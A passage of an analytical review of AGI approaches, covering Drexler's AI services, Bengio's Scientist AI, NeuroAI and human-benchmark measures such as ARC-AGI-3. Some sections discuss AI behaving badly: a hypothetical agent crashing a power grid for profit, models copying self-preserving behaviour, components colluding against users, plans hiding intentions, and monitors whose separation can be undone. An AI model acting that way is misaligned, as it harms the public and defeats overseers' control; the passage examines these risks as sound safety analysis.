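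This is one of the stronger parts of his case, because it describes how research groups already improve their tools. His further claim, that such progress would be easy to control, has less support. He argues that people need not check every step of basic research, because a new algorithm has no effect on the world until somebody puts it into an application. But a hidden flaw in a widely used component would spread to everything developers build with it, and the faster the cycle runs, the less time people have to find the flaw.

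### Concessions and later essays

Drexler concedes that human-like learning may be essential to developing general learning ability. Human intelligence is the only known example of that ability, and it arose from open-ended interaction with the world. He would also be surprised if machines could gain human-like practical skills in any other way. But he denies that a machine trained this way must have human-like life goals, and he suggests that developers could extract its skills and put them into narrower systems. Researchers might therefore need to educate a machine somewhat like a child to create a capability, which they could then sell as a service that isn't childlike.

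He also accepts that a general pool of services could build the agents he considers unnecessary. He expects somebody to create AGI unless others actively prevent it, because so many people want to. He gives the example of a reinforcement learning system with internet access and the objective of moving as much money as possible into certain accounts. It might bet against a company's shares and then crash a power grid to lower their price.

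In the 2019 report, Drexler doubted that developers would gain much by training one undifferentiated system on radically different tasks. That doubt has aged badly, since general-purpose language models now translate, write software and summarise legal documents. His later position depends less on specialised components. He has since explained that his architecture describes roles and relationships, not the systems that fill them, so one general model could serve as a planner in one place and a critic in another. As he put it in the subtitle of a June 2025 essay in his series *AI Prospects*, "even being a generalist becomes a specialized role". This position keeps the division of labour but gives up much of his original prediction about how developers would build the parts.

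The later essays rely more on what selection favours. Drexler (2025), in *Why AI Systems Don’t Want Anything*, points out that an animal that fails to preserve itself leaves no descendants, so the need to survive shaped everything else about animals. Training adjusts a model's parameters to improve its performance on tasks, and the model's own survival is not one of those tasks. He compares this with breeding dogs or cattle for traits that people find useful. He thinks the result is "responsive agency", in which a system applies its intelligence when someone gives it a task or role. Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, similarly distinguishes the fixed drives of evolved creatures from the narrow, context-dependent targets of software.

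The essay's title is stronger than its argument. Drexler acknowledges that language models learn from text by people who want to survive and gain power, and can act as if they want the same things when the context prompts it. Reinforcement learning, design choices and commercial pressure can also produce systems that pursue their own goals. He calls this "contingent agency" because it depends on conditions that developers could change. This suggests the problem can be solved, but a model that copies self-preserving behaviour may do just as much damage as one with a deep drive to survive. He also expects systems selected to please people to cause a different kind of harm, and cites social media feeds that maximise attention at their users' expense.

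Drexler's January 2026 synthesis of the series, *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, describes intelligence as a resource people can direct, not an entity they have to bargain with. It cites developers' increasing use of systems that combine several models and tools as support for his view. This support is limited, since a company can combine models into an agent as easily as into a service. The essay is itself a small example of divided work, in which Claude, an AI model, identified and summarised the core ideas of the earlier essays, and Drexler steered the revisions and edited the result.

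### Whether the pool is an agent under another name

Drexler argues that a collection of programs that proposes plans, carries them out and corrects its mistakes differs in structure from an agent spread over several machines, even though the two look rather alike. The space agency's managers can put a question to the designer, a rival designer or a critic, and compare the answers. Someone who treats the whole pool as one agent assumes that these separate channels don't exist.

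A group may also lack consistent preferences even when each of its members has them. Suppose three advisory systems rank three designs. The first ranks them A, B, C; the second B, C, A; and the third C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. The majority's preferences are circular, so no utility function can represent them. An economy likewise need not have a will or a plan, even though it tends to accumulate resources and improve its technology.

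These replies show that a pool of services need not amount to a single agent with aims of its own, but not that it never will. In the broad sense of the word, the whole Moon project, including its managers, is already an agent. Who sets the goal and who can drop it matter more. If the agency replaced its managers with a program that chose each new goal based on the last results, the same components would form an agent with a lasting purpose. Drexler himself says there is "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents.

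His safeguards also depend on the components staying independent. In 2019 he listed conditions that make it easier for systems to collude against their users, including a small number of systems, similar histories and objectives, and repeated decisions that all of them can observe. Copies of one language model serving as planner, critic and monitor would have very similar histories. To provide real checks, an agency would have to use models with different training, or at least give its models opposed tasks and limit communication among them.

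Written plans help people supervise the pool, but only to a limited extent. In *The Open Agency Model*, Drexler contrasts agents, whose plans may be internal and opaque, with agencies, whose components pass plans to one another in a form others can interpret. A commenter on the piece objects that a single general system could write out its plans too, and that people should also examine what happens inside the networks. The objection is fair, since a readable plan may leave out whatever its author had reason to hide.

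### Scientist AI

Another approach is to take the goals out of the components themselves. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern neural networks, proposed this with colleagues in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) and founded the non-profit LawZero to pursue it. Their Scientist AI would explain observations and answer questions, without acting in the world to achieve anything. They want it to treat what people write as evidence to explain, whereas a language model learns to imitate it.

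The design has two main parts. A world model generates theories that could explain the data and estimates how probable each one is. An inference system then answers questions by averaging over the theories:

P(answer | question, data) = Σ P(answer | question, theory) × P(theory | data).

Suppose patients in a small trial recovered after taking a new drug. One theory, with a probability of 0.7, is that the drug works, in which case the next patient has a 60 per cent chance of recovering. The other, with a probability of 0.3, is that the trial happened to recruit healthier people, in which case the chance is 20 per cent. The system would calculate the next patient's chance of recovery as 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.48. Considering both theories guards against overconfidence and lets researchers identify the experiment that would best distinguish them.

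Bengio and colleagues suggest using such a system to help human scientists and to supervise AI agents that others have built. Before an agent acted, the Scientist AI would estimate the chance that the action would cause harm, and a simple program would block it if the estimate was too high. The predictor would need a lot of knowledge about agents but no lasting goal. Much of the Moon project could use such a predictor, since checking a design and forecasting a failure both involve questions that have correct answers.

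The 2025 paper is a proposal, not a report on a finished system. No computer could consider every possible theory, so the method uses neural networks to approximate the probabilities, and its safety depends partly on how good the approximation is. The separation between predicting and acting is also easy to undo with a program that repeatedly queries the predictor for the action most likely to achieve some goal and then carries out that action. Bengio's approach keeps goals out of the predictor, but the people who deploy it would still have to keep them out of the surrounding software.

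### AI that seems to be a person

Mustafa Suleyman, then head of Microsoft AI, objected to artificial persons for a different reason in *We Must Build AI for People; Not to Be a Person* (2025). He worried about what he called seemingly conscious AI, which would show the outward signs of consciousness whether or not it was conscious. He thought developers could build it within a few years, mostly with existing techniques, by combining fluent language, an empathetic personality, a long memory, claims about its feelings, and apparent goals.

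Suleyman saw no evidence that the AI of the time was conscious, but he worried that many users would believe it was, become attached to it, and campaign for its rights. He wanted companies to build useful assistants that present themselves only as AI and show as few signs of consciousness as possible. Drexler tried to show that intellectual work can be done without agents, whereas Suleyman's proposal leaves room for them. For example, an assistant could plan a holiday and book the flights without claiming to look forward to the trip.

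Most of the features on his list add little to the jobs in the Moon project. A critic can find the missing propellant without claiming to enjoy finding faults. Memory is the main exception, because long projects depend on it, but a project can keep a record of decisions without presenting it as a person's life story. The case is harder to make for tutoring or counselling, where clients may be paying partly for a consistent and sympathetic manner.

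## The case for the brain as a template

Drexler concedes that human intelligence is the only known example of general learning ability. This is the main reason people give for copying the brain. In *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test*, Feather, Khosla and colleagues (2025) write that the brain may not be the ceiling of intelligence, but it is the only example that everyone accepts. NeuroAI is the attempt to design AI using findings about human and animal brains. Copying the brain can mean at least four different projects, and success in one may have little bearing on the others.

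### What to copy

The most literal way to use the brain as a template is whole brain emulation, which Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom laid out in a 2008 roadmap. Engineers would scan a brain finely enough to record its cells and connections, convert the scan into a software model of each cell, and run the result. They would need to know how neurons behave but not how the brain as a whole thinks, which is an advantage while nobody has a theory of intelligence. But a wiring diagram leaves out much of what an emulation needs. The one biologists published in 1986 for a roundworm with 302 neurons didn't show how strongly each connection acts or how experience changes it, so it was not enough to make a simulated worm behave like a real one.

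Other researchers want to copy how the brain learns and ignore most of its wiring. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, divides the brain into a learning subsystem and a steering subsystem. The learning subsystem makes up most of the brain and contains almost no knowledge at birth. The steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, has inborn circuits that determine what feels good or bad. In 2016, the neuroscientist Adam Marblestone and two colleagues similarly argued that the brain trains itself on many inborn objectives, which differ between regions and change with age. Suppose that a baby's steering circuits trigger alarm in response to anything small that scuttles. The learning subsystem learns to predict the alarm, and years later the word "spider" can cause a shiver, although no gene encodes the word. An engineer who copied only the learning subsystem would still have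 to choose what to use in place of the inborn alarms and rewards, and that choice would strongly influence the machine's goals.

Demis Hassabis, the head of the AI company DeepMind, and three colleagues were more interested in the brain's division into parts. Their 2017 review covers attention, short-term memory and memory for events. One example is a DeepMind program that learned to play Atari video games. It stored its past moves and trained on them again later, much as the hippocampus, a region involved in forming memories, seems to replay recent experiences. The review also suggests using the brain to check ideas that engineers reach without it. If researchers later find the same method in the brain, that is evidence that it can be part of a general intelligence.

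The fourth project is to give machines the knowledge that infants start with. Brenden Lake and colleagues argued in 2017 that children have an early grasp of physics, such as that objects persist when out of sight, and of psychology, such as that people have goals. Their best-known example is the Atari game *Frostbite*, in which the player builds an igloo by jumping on ice floes. The DeepMind program trained on the game for about 924 hours, while the professional player it competed against had practised for about two hours. A person can also switch to a new goal, such as getting the lowest possible score, without relearning the game from scratch.

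These projects rest partly on competing views of the brain. *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine*, an online article, contrasts the view in its title with "evolved modularity", the idea that evolution built many specialised mental tools. If the brain is mostly one powerful learning system, engineers can copy its learning algorithm and ignore most of the other details. But that approach would miss much of what makes people capable if the brain is mostly a set of specialised tools.

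### Starting with a beaver

*Catalyzing Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI* (Zador, Escola and colleagues, 2022) argues that engineers should begin with animals. Its 27 authors include Marblestone, Bengio and Yann LeCun, another pioneer of neural networks. They propose an "embodied Turing test", which an artificial animal passes if its behaviour is indistinguishable from the real animal's. For example, an artificial beaver would have to build a dam, and an artificial squirrel would have to jump through trees. Researchers would start with worms and flies and work up to fish, rodents and primates, using neuroscientists' existing recordings of behaviour and brain activity.

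Proponents of using the brain as a template argue that the circuits animals use to sense and move, which evolution has been refining for over 500 million years, can already adapt and generalise from a few observations. Abstract thought evolved recently. If they are right, most of the work of building a general intelligence is in matching what animals can do, and going from there to human intelligence is a comparatively small step.

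This argument is stronger for robots than for intellectual work. Language models learned to write software and prove theorems without any of the beaver's skills, so a machine can evidently acquire much of the recent addition without its evolutionary foundation. But the models learned from text whose authors had that foundation, and some kinds of reasoning about the physical world may be hard to learn from text alone.

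### Twenty watts

The brain runs on about 20 watts, while training GPT-3 took over 1,000 megawatt-hours, according to Zador and colleagues. The two figures are in different units, since a watt measures the rate of energy use and a megawatt-hour measures an amount. A brain running at 20 watts for a year uses

20 W × 8,760 hours ≈ 175 kilowatt-hours,

or about 3.2 megawatt-hours by the age of 18. Training GPT-3 therefore used as much energy as about 300 brains use in growing up.

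That makes the brain look extremely efficient, but developers train a model once and then copy it, while every person has to grow up separately. Divided among a million users, the energy used to train GPT-3 comes to one kilowatt-hour each, which a brain uses in about two days. Running the model takes additional energy, and a full comparison would also have to count the energy used per task.

Zador and colleagues attribute the brain's energy efficiency partly to its hardware. Neurons communicate by brief electrical pulses and use far more energy when firing than when silent, but many neurons in the cortex may fire less than once a second on average. The brain also tolerates unreliable parts, and at some connections only one signal in ten gets through. An engineer could build chips that work this way and use them to run a program that is nothing like human thought. The energy comparison is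 therefore a good reason to study neurons but a much weaker reason to copy human reasoning. It supports copying human reasoning only to the extent that the efficiency comes from the brain's algorithms, such as its use of feedback loops to handle sequences. Zador and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to train such loops efficiently.

### A child's words and a model's tokens

Children also learn language from much less of it than models do. The organisers of BabyLM, a competition to train language models on child-sized amounts of text, use an estimate that children hear 2 to 7 million words a year. That comes to between 24 and 84 million words by the age of 12, which they round up to 100 million. Meta reported training its Llama 3 models, released in 2024, on more than 15 trillion tokens. Dividing one by the other gives

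15,000,000,000,000 ÷ 100,000,000 = 150,000.

A token is about three-quarters of an English word, so the model received roughly 110,000 times as many words as the child.

The ratio leaves out the child's other senses. LeCun has estimated in lectures that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and that the optic nerves carry about 2 megabytes per second. The total is about 10¹⁴ bytes, slightly more than the model's 15 trillion tokens take up as text. But most of what the eyes receive is repetitive, since a room looks much the same from one second to the next. Children who are blind from birth also learn to speak and to reason about the world, so sight cannot explain the whole gap.

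Evolution supplies information too. Zador and colleagues point out that animals are born with many of the skills they need or can pick them up quickly. But the human genome limits how much knowledge evolution can pass on directly. It has about 3 billion letters, each one of four, so it can hold at most 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes, and much of that has nothing to do with the brain. Llama 3's training text was tens of thousands of times larger. A large store of facts would not fit in the genome, so evolution must mainly contribute compact rules for growing and training a brain.

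This partly restores the argument for using the brain as a template. A small set of inborn rules can apparently make learning far more efficient, and engineers could in principle find and use them. But evolution needed an enormous number of animal lives to select those rules, and it may be easier to collect more text than to work out what the rules are.

### Two debts to neuroscience

Supporters of NeuroAI also appeal to history. Zador and colleagues trace several advances in computing to the study of brains, beginning with the standard design of the digital computer, for which John von Neumann drew on the little that was known about the brain in the 1940s. Researchers have usually borrowed selectively. James McClelland, a psychologist who helped to revive neural networks in the 1980s, recalls in *Could the AI of our dreams ever become reality?* that his group wanted to capture the properties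 that let the brain combine many weak clues at once, not just to simulate it. People combine clues this way when they suddenly see a dalmatian in a picture of black blotches, none of which looks like part of a dog by itself.

Convolutional networks, which transformed image recognition after 2012, are the clearest debt. Around 1960, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found cells in the visual cortex of cats that respond to an edge at a particular angle in a particular place. Other cells respond to the same edge anywhere in a small area. In 1980, Kunihiko Fukushima built a network that alternated layers of these two kinds. LeCun and others later trained similar networks to read handwritten digits. In the modern version, a small filter w slides across the image x and calculates

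y(i, j) = Σ w(a, b) × x(i + a, j + b),

where a and b run over the few pixels that the filter covers. A filter of three pixels by three needs only nine adjustable numbers, wherever in the picture the edge may be. Connecting every pixel of a 100-by-100 image to every unit in a layer of the same size would take 100 million.

Engineers took the local detectors and the layers from neuroscience, but not the whole design. The formula uses one set of connection strengths at every point of the visual field, and the brain has no known way to do this. The usual training method, backpropagation, works out how much each connection contributed to an error. It came from mathematics and engineering, and neuroscientists still disagree about whether the brain does anything similar. The borrowed idea took decades to prove useful, which Zador and colleagues attribute to the lack of people trained in both fields.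 Slow computers and a shortage of labelled pictures probably mattered at least as much.

Temporal-difference learning, a method of reinforcement learning, has a more tangled history. It trains a system to predict future reward by correcting each prediction in the light of the next one. The correction is

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s),

where V(s) is the reward the system expected from its situation s, r is the reward it has just received, V(s′) is what it expects from its new situation, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that reduces the weight of later rewards. Suppose a light comes on shortly before a monkey receives juice worth 1. If the monkey expects nothing, then δ is 1 when the juice arrives. Once it has learned that the light predicts juice, δ is 1 + 0 − 1 = 0 at that moment. If the juice fails to arrive, δ is −1.

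Richard Sutton, who later wrote *The Bitter Lesson*, developed temporal-difference learning with Andrew Barto in the 1980s, drawing on psychologists' models of how animals learn from surprise. Wolfram Schultz separately recorded neurons in monkeys that release dopamine, a chemical involved in motivation. The neurons fired when the monkeys received unexpected juice. After training, they fired at the light that predicted the juice instead, and they fell silent when the expected juice didn't come. In the 1990s, researchers including Peter Dayan and Read Montague recognised this pattern as δ, the prediction error in temporal-difference learning.

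The idea thus passed from the study of animal behaviour to computer science, and then to neuroscience. Zador and colleagues say that both animal behaviour and neural activity inspired reinforcement learning, but the recordings of dopamine neurons came too late to have inspired this method. They better support Hassabis's other use of neuroscience, as a check on existing methods. Engineering and evolution seem to have produced the same solution, which suggests that it is a good one for any system that learns from delayed rewards.

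Recent borrowing from the brain is harder to find. Zador and colleagues say that attention, the central mechanism in today's language models, was only loosely inspired by the brain, and they consider the lack of contact between neuroscience and AI a missed opportunity. In *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026), Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues still describe the two fields as only loosely connected and argue that closer contact would make AI more efficient and broader in scope. Recent borrowing may instead be scarce because engineers have already taken the ideas that were easy to use.

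### LeCun's six modules

LeCun is one of the best-known critics of the idea that human intelligence is general, but he has also published one of the most detailed designs that borrow the brain's division of labour. His 2022 paper on autonomous machine intelligence, written when he was Meta's chief AI scientist, proposes six modules. The table shows how they would apply to a robot clearing a dinner table.

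| Module | What it does | When clearing the table | Suggested counterpart in the brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Configurator | Prepares the other modules for the task | Sets perception to look for dishes | Prefrontal areas for executive control |
| Perception | Estimates the current state of the world | Locates a glass near the edge | Sensory areas of the cortex |
| World model | Predicts the results of possible actions | Predicts that pulling the cloth will tip the glass | Parts of the prefrontal cortex |
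| Cost | Scores states, using fixed drives and a trained critic that predicts later costs | Gives a bad score to broken glass, and to a glass about to fall | Amygdala for the drives, prefrontal cortex for the critic |
| Short-term memory | Stores past, present and predicted states with their costs | Keeps the position of a cup hidden behind a jug | Hippocampus |
| Actor | Proposes actions and looks for the cheapest sequence | Plans to lift the glass before pulling the cloth | Premotor cortex |

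To plan, the actor proposes a series of actions a₁ to a_T. The world model W predicts each new state from the last, and the actor adjusts its proposal to make the total cost C as low as possible:

minimise Σ C(sₜ), where sₜ₊₁ = W(sₜ, aₜ).

If pulling the cloth straight away has a predicted penalty of 9 and lifting the glass first has a predicted penalty of 2, the robot lifts the glass, then looks again and plans the next step. The world model works with abstract descriptions, so it can predict that the glass will fall without predicting the shape of every splinter.

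Planning like this is slow, so LeCun's system also learns quick reactions that reproduce the results of its planning. Zador and colleagues describe the same principle in animals, whose movements begin as deliberate plans and become fast reflexes with practice.

LeCun's two positions are compatible, since a specialised brain can still have design features worth copying. It is less clear how much his argument depends on the brain. Any machine that plans needs an estimate of its situation, a way to predict what its actions will do, and a way to score the results, and an engineer could work out that list without studying the brain. The fixed drives are a more distinctive borrowing from the brain. They resemble Byrnes's steering subsystem, and they make the machine an agent with lasting preferences, which Drexler's services would not need.

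### Partners in thought

Another argument for making AI human-like is that people could cooperate with it more easily, which doesn't depend on the brain being good at solving problems. Katherine Collins and colleagues proposed in 2024 that developers should build "thought partners" that understand their users, that their users can understand, and that know enough about the world to be useful. Ying and colleagues cite this work to support their point that human-like partners are easier to predict, and add that predictable partners take less mental effort to work with.

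If a diagnostic program gives a doctor only an 83 per cent chance of a disease and she disagrees, she can only accept the number or ignore it. If the program also lists the diseases it evaluated and the findings for and against each, she can notice that it relied on a blood test from before the patient's treatment, an error that neither she nor the program would have caught alone.

This requires the machine to resemble a person only where the two interact. Gomila and Müller (2012), in *Challenges for Artificial Cognitive Systems*, observe that a machine need not physically resemble people for them to interact with it intelligently. Ying and colleagues note that a system might reach human-like judgements through internal representations that are nothing like a person's. But a program that calculates in an unfamiliar way and then writes a familiar-sounding explanation could badly mislead the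 doctor, because she would be checking reasons that had no effect on the answer. The explanation has to follow the calculation closely enough for her to find its errors, which requires an accurate account of the process more than a human-like process.

### Can a machine learn human behaviour from data?

Drexler and Sutton doubt that copying people is necessary. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), van Rooij, Guest and colleagues go further and claim to prove that creating human-like or human-level cognition by learning from data is intractable. A problem is intractable if the resources needed to solve it grow so fast with its size that no realistic computer could handle large cases.

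Their proof gives an imaginary engineer, Dr Ingenia, every advantage. She can draw as many examples as she has time for from a distribution D, each consisting of a situation s and something a person might do in it. The examples contain no errors, and she may use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet. The proof assumes that human thought is a form of computation, so a suitable program exists. She has to find a program A, small enough to fit in her computer's memory, for which

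Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ|/|B| + ε(n).

B is the set of all possible behaviours, Bₛ is the set of those that a person might show in situation s, and n is the amount of information needed to describe a situation. If 5 of 100 possible replies would be human-like, a random guess succeeds 5 per cent of the time. Her program has to beat that rate by a margin ε(n), which can be small but must not shrink too quickly as situations become more complex. She also doesn't have to succeed every time she tries.

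The proof then connects her task to a problem that the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara showed in 2022 to be intractable. The problem gives inputs with yes-or-no labels and guarantees that either a small, efficient program predicts every label or no small program does appreciably better than chance. The goal is to tell which is true. If Dr Ingenia had an efficient learning method, anyone could give it these inputs as "situations" and the labels as "behaviours", run it several times, and test the best resulting program on fresh examples. If that program did appreciably better than chance, the first case would hold, and otherwise the second. This would solve Hirahara's problem efficiently, which is impossible under standard assumptions, so no such learning method exists.

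van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any system built in the next few decades will be a "decoy" that only appears human-like and goes wrong in exponentially many situations. They also rule out building a mind piece by piece, because joining the pieces efficiently would amount to solving the whole problem efficiently.

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, finds the gap in the step that applies the learning method to Hirahara's examples. Those examples can follow any pattern that a computer can generate efficiently, including patterns scrambled by cryptography. Dr Ingenia's method was only supposed to work on human behaviour, which is highly structured. For example, chess players mostly follow the rules, and people writing English seldom produce random letters. The proof shows that no efficient method can learn every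 pattern, which computer scientists already knew, but it doesn't show that human behaviour is hard to learn.

In support, he points out that nothing in the mathematics refers to people, so the same proof would show that machines cannot learn to classify the photographs in ImageNet, which they learned to do years ago. It would even rule out learning to tell bright images from dark ones.

The objection succeeds, and repairing the proof would be difficult. Someone would have to define human behaviour mathematically and then show that it contains patterns no efficient method can learn. One candidate is carrying out complicated procedures, such as encrypting a message with pencil and paper. Guerzhoy replies that this behaviour may become easy to learn if the data includes the person's working. If the data leaves out a secret key, no learner could succeed, but we would learn nothing interesting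 about intelligence from that failure. He claims only that nobody has proved that machines can't learn human-like behaviour.

A repaired proof would also have to account for inductive biases, since a method that fails on arbitrary data can do well on data that suits its biases. Guerzhoy gives the example of convolutional networks, whose biases suit natural images and made ImageNet manageable. Those biases came partly from studies of the cat's visual cortex. If a general-purpose method struggles to learn human behaviour, the brain is an obvious place to look for biases that would make it easier. Even a sound proof would not rule out brain emulation, because an emulator works from a brain scan rather than samples of behaviour.

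Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, argue for impossibility on different grounds. They hold that people and their surroundings are complex systems that no mathematical model can capture. Many such systems are non-ergodic, which means roughly that even a very long record of their past is not a reliable guide to what they will do next. This is a serious obstacle to predicting a particular person's life or the course of an economy. But people cope with the same surroundings using rough and often mistaken models, so Landgrebe and Smith also need to explain why a machine could not do the same.

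## The case for human ability as a yardstick only

Researchers can test whether a machine does what people can do, whether or not it could learn to think like a person. Those who use human ability only as a yardstick run this test and leave open how the machine works. Employers, scientists and governments mostly want to know which human tasks a machine can take on, and that is worth knowing even if, as some critics argue, human intelligence is less general than it seems. The difficulty is choosing the tasks, the people to compare the machine with, and a way to combine the results.

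### Levels of AGI

Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, reviewed nine earlier definitions of AGI for Google DeepMind and concluded that a good one should describe what a system can do, not how it does it. They argue that AGI need not think as people do or be conscious. Transformers, the network design behind today's language models, succeed without learning the way people do, which they say suggests that AGI doesn't require copying the brain. They allow that how a system works could matter to later definitions if researchers get better at understanding what happens inside a network.

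Their scale combines performance with breadth. The examples are from 2023.

| Level | Performance compared with people | Narrow example | General example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT |
| Competent | At least as good as the median skilled adult | Siri, a voice assistant | None |
| Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly, a grammar checker | None |
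| Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go | None |
| Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | None |

A system is compared only with people who have the relevant skill, so its English essays are judged against those of fluent, literate adults. A general system has to reach the threshold on most non-physical tasks, including learning new skills and knowing when to ask for help. What matters is what the system can do, whether or not anyone uses it for that purpose. A program that can draft wills would count even where the law reserves that job for solicitors.

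The word "most" is imprecise, because a system could pass on one list of tasks and fail on another. Morris and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can classify systems unambiguously without a standard set of tasks. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) recounts that Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel also criticised them for treating breadth as either narrow or general. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's own scale, in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), grades generality by how many kinds of task an agent has mastered.

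### How efficiently a system learns

The AI researcher François Chollet proposed a different measure in 2019. He objected that developers can buy skill at almost any single task with enough built-in knowledge or training data, so skill alone says little about intelligence. He defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills over a range of tasks, given its prior knowledge, its experience and how far the tasks differ from what it has already met. Leaving out the averaging over tasks and ways of teaching them, each task contributes roughly

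skill reached × difficulty of generalising ÷ (prior knowledge + experience).

Suppose two programs each start with 10 units of relevant knowledge and learn a card game equally well, so a test of skill at the game would rate them equal. One needs 10 units of experience to learn it and the other needs 10,000. If skill is divided by the sum of knowledge and experience, the divisor is 20 for the first program and 10,010 for the second, so the first scores about 500 times higher.

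Nobody can calculate these quantities exactly for a real system, because Chollet defines them by the length of the shortest program that would do a job, and no general method can find that length. He therefore also published a practical test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the test-taker must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The puzzles rely on knowledge that nearly everyone has, such as what an object is and how to count, so that people and machines start on roughly equal terms.

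### A score out of 100

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, define AGI as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as a well-educated adult's. They take their list of abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built over a century by finding groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well. The list has ten domains, each worth 10 points.

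| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

The totals depend heavily on weighting the domains equally. GPT-5 scores 36 out of 40 points (90 per cent) on the first four domains and 21 out of 60 (35 per cent) on the other six. Hendrycks and colleagues chose equal weights to reward breadth and accept that other weights could be reasonable.

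Adding up the domains can also hide a serious weakness. A system with full marks in nine domains, worth 10 per cent each, and none for storing new memories would score 90 per cent. If an insurer hired it to assess claims, it would have to relearn the company's rules, its colleagues' names and the history of every open case each morning. Hendrycks and colleagues give a similar example and recommend publishing the score for each domain along with the total.

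Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, replaces the ordinary average with a family of averages,

Mₚ = ((s₁ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) ÷ n)^(1/p),

where s₁ to sₙ are the domain scores. When p is 1, this is the ordinary average, and lower values of p penalise weak domains more. The forgetful assessor scores 90 when p is 1 and 81 when p is ½, and its score falls to zero as p does. Fourati then averages the results for p between −1 and 1, which would give the assessor between 35 and 40 per cent. GPT-4 drops from 27 to 7, and GPT-5 from 58 (Fourati's total is a point higher than the published one) to 24. This is a better warning of a missing ability, but the range of p is as much a matter of choice as the equal weights. It would also penalise a system for poor memory when the customer only wants single documents translated.

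Developers can work around a missing memory by giving the model a long record to reread or a database to search. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and argue that they are inefficient and fail on tasks that need weeks of accumulated context. If they do fail, a test of performance on those tasks should show it. But suppose an AI claims assessor with a well-organised archive did a year's work as well as a person. Refusing to count the archive as memory would then mean judging the machine by how it works rather than by how well it performs. Hendrycks and colleagues tend to do this when they look for the underlying abilities that psychologists found in people, so they still use human cognition partly as a model.

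In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) come closer to using human ability only as a yardstick. Their framework, a successor to Morris's from the same company, tests how well a system keeps track of information over time, regardless of how the system stores it. They also use ten abilities, but theirs include attention, social understanding and metacognition (knowledge and control of one's own thinking). They would give people and machines the same private tasks, instructions and tools, then report the percentage of people the system outperforms on each ability. They acknowledge that good tests don't yet exist for much of the list.

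The result also depends on which people the AI is compared with. Burnell and colleagues want a representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school. Morris and colleagues would compare a program that writes legal arguments with the median lawyer. The program could write a better argument than 95 per cent of the first group and still fall short of that lawyer. Whether it counts as human-level then depends on whether the user would otherwise have asked a layperson or a lawyer.

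### ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3, the latest version of Chollet's test, replaces fixed puzzles with unfamiliar interactive environments. The test-taker has to explore, work out the goal, and plan how to reach it. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes every version of the test as designed to be "easy for humans, hard for AI", so machines score low at launch partly because of how the designers chose the tasks.

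The test measures how few actions a system needs to complete each level compared with people. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) gives the score for a level as

(human actions ÷ AI actions)².

The human figure is the paper's "upper-median best" action count, not the count from the single fastest run. If the human figure is 10 actions and the AI takes 100, the AI scores 1 per cent on that level. If the AI takes 20, it scores 25 per cent. Level scores combine into a score for each environment, and the final result is the average over all environments.

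People can solve every environment in the ARC Prize Foundation's test, whereas the leading AI models scored below 1 per cent when it was released in March 2026. A model's score also depends on its harness, the program that connects it to the game and keeps a record of earlier moves.

In a long game, the harness may have to keep only some of that record. If a model discovers that blue doors need a key and the harness drops that part, the model has to discover it again. Suppose a person needs 20 actions for the level, and the model would have matched that but wastes five relearning the rule. It scores (20 ÷ 25)² = 64 per cent, whereas without squaring it would score 80 per cent.

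Giving every model the same harness makes the models easier to compare. Testing a model with the harness a customer would use gives a better idea of what that customer could get done. Burnell and colleagues favour testing the whole system, since outsiders often can't separate a model from its tools. They concede that this is like saying a calculator makes a person more intelligent, and they want the human participants, at a minimum, to have the same tools.

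Even a perfect score would reflect only part of Chollet's definition of intelligence, because counting actions measures the experience a system needs during the test but not what it learned in training. A model that had practised on thousands of similar games would have used far more experience than its action count suggests.

A high score also doesn't show that the machine reasons like a person. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports a large study of people attempting the original ARC puzzles, in which the puzzles that were hard for people were not reliably the ones hard for AI. That suggests people and AI use different methods. Human ability can still serve as a yardstick, but testers can't assume that a machine will manage the tasks people find easy because it has managed the ones they find difficult.

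### Checking the yardstick

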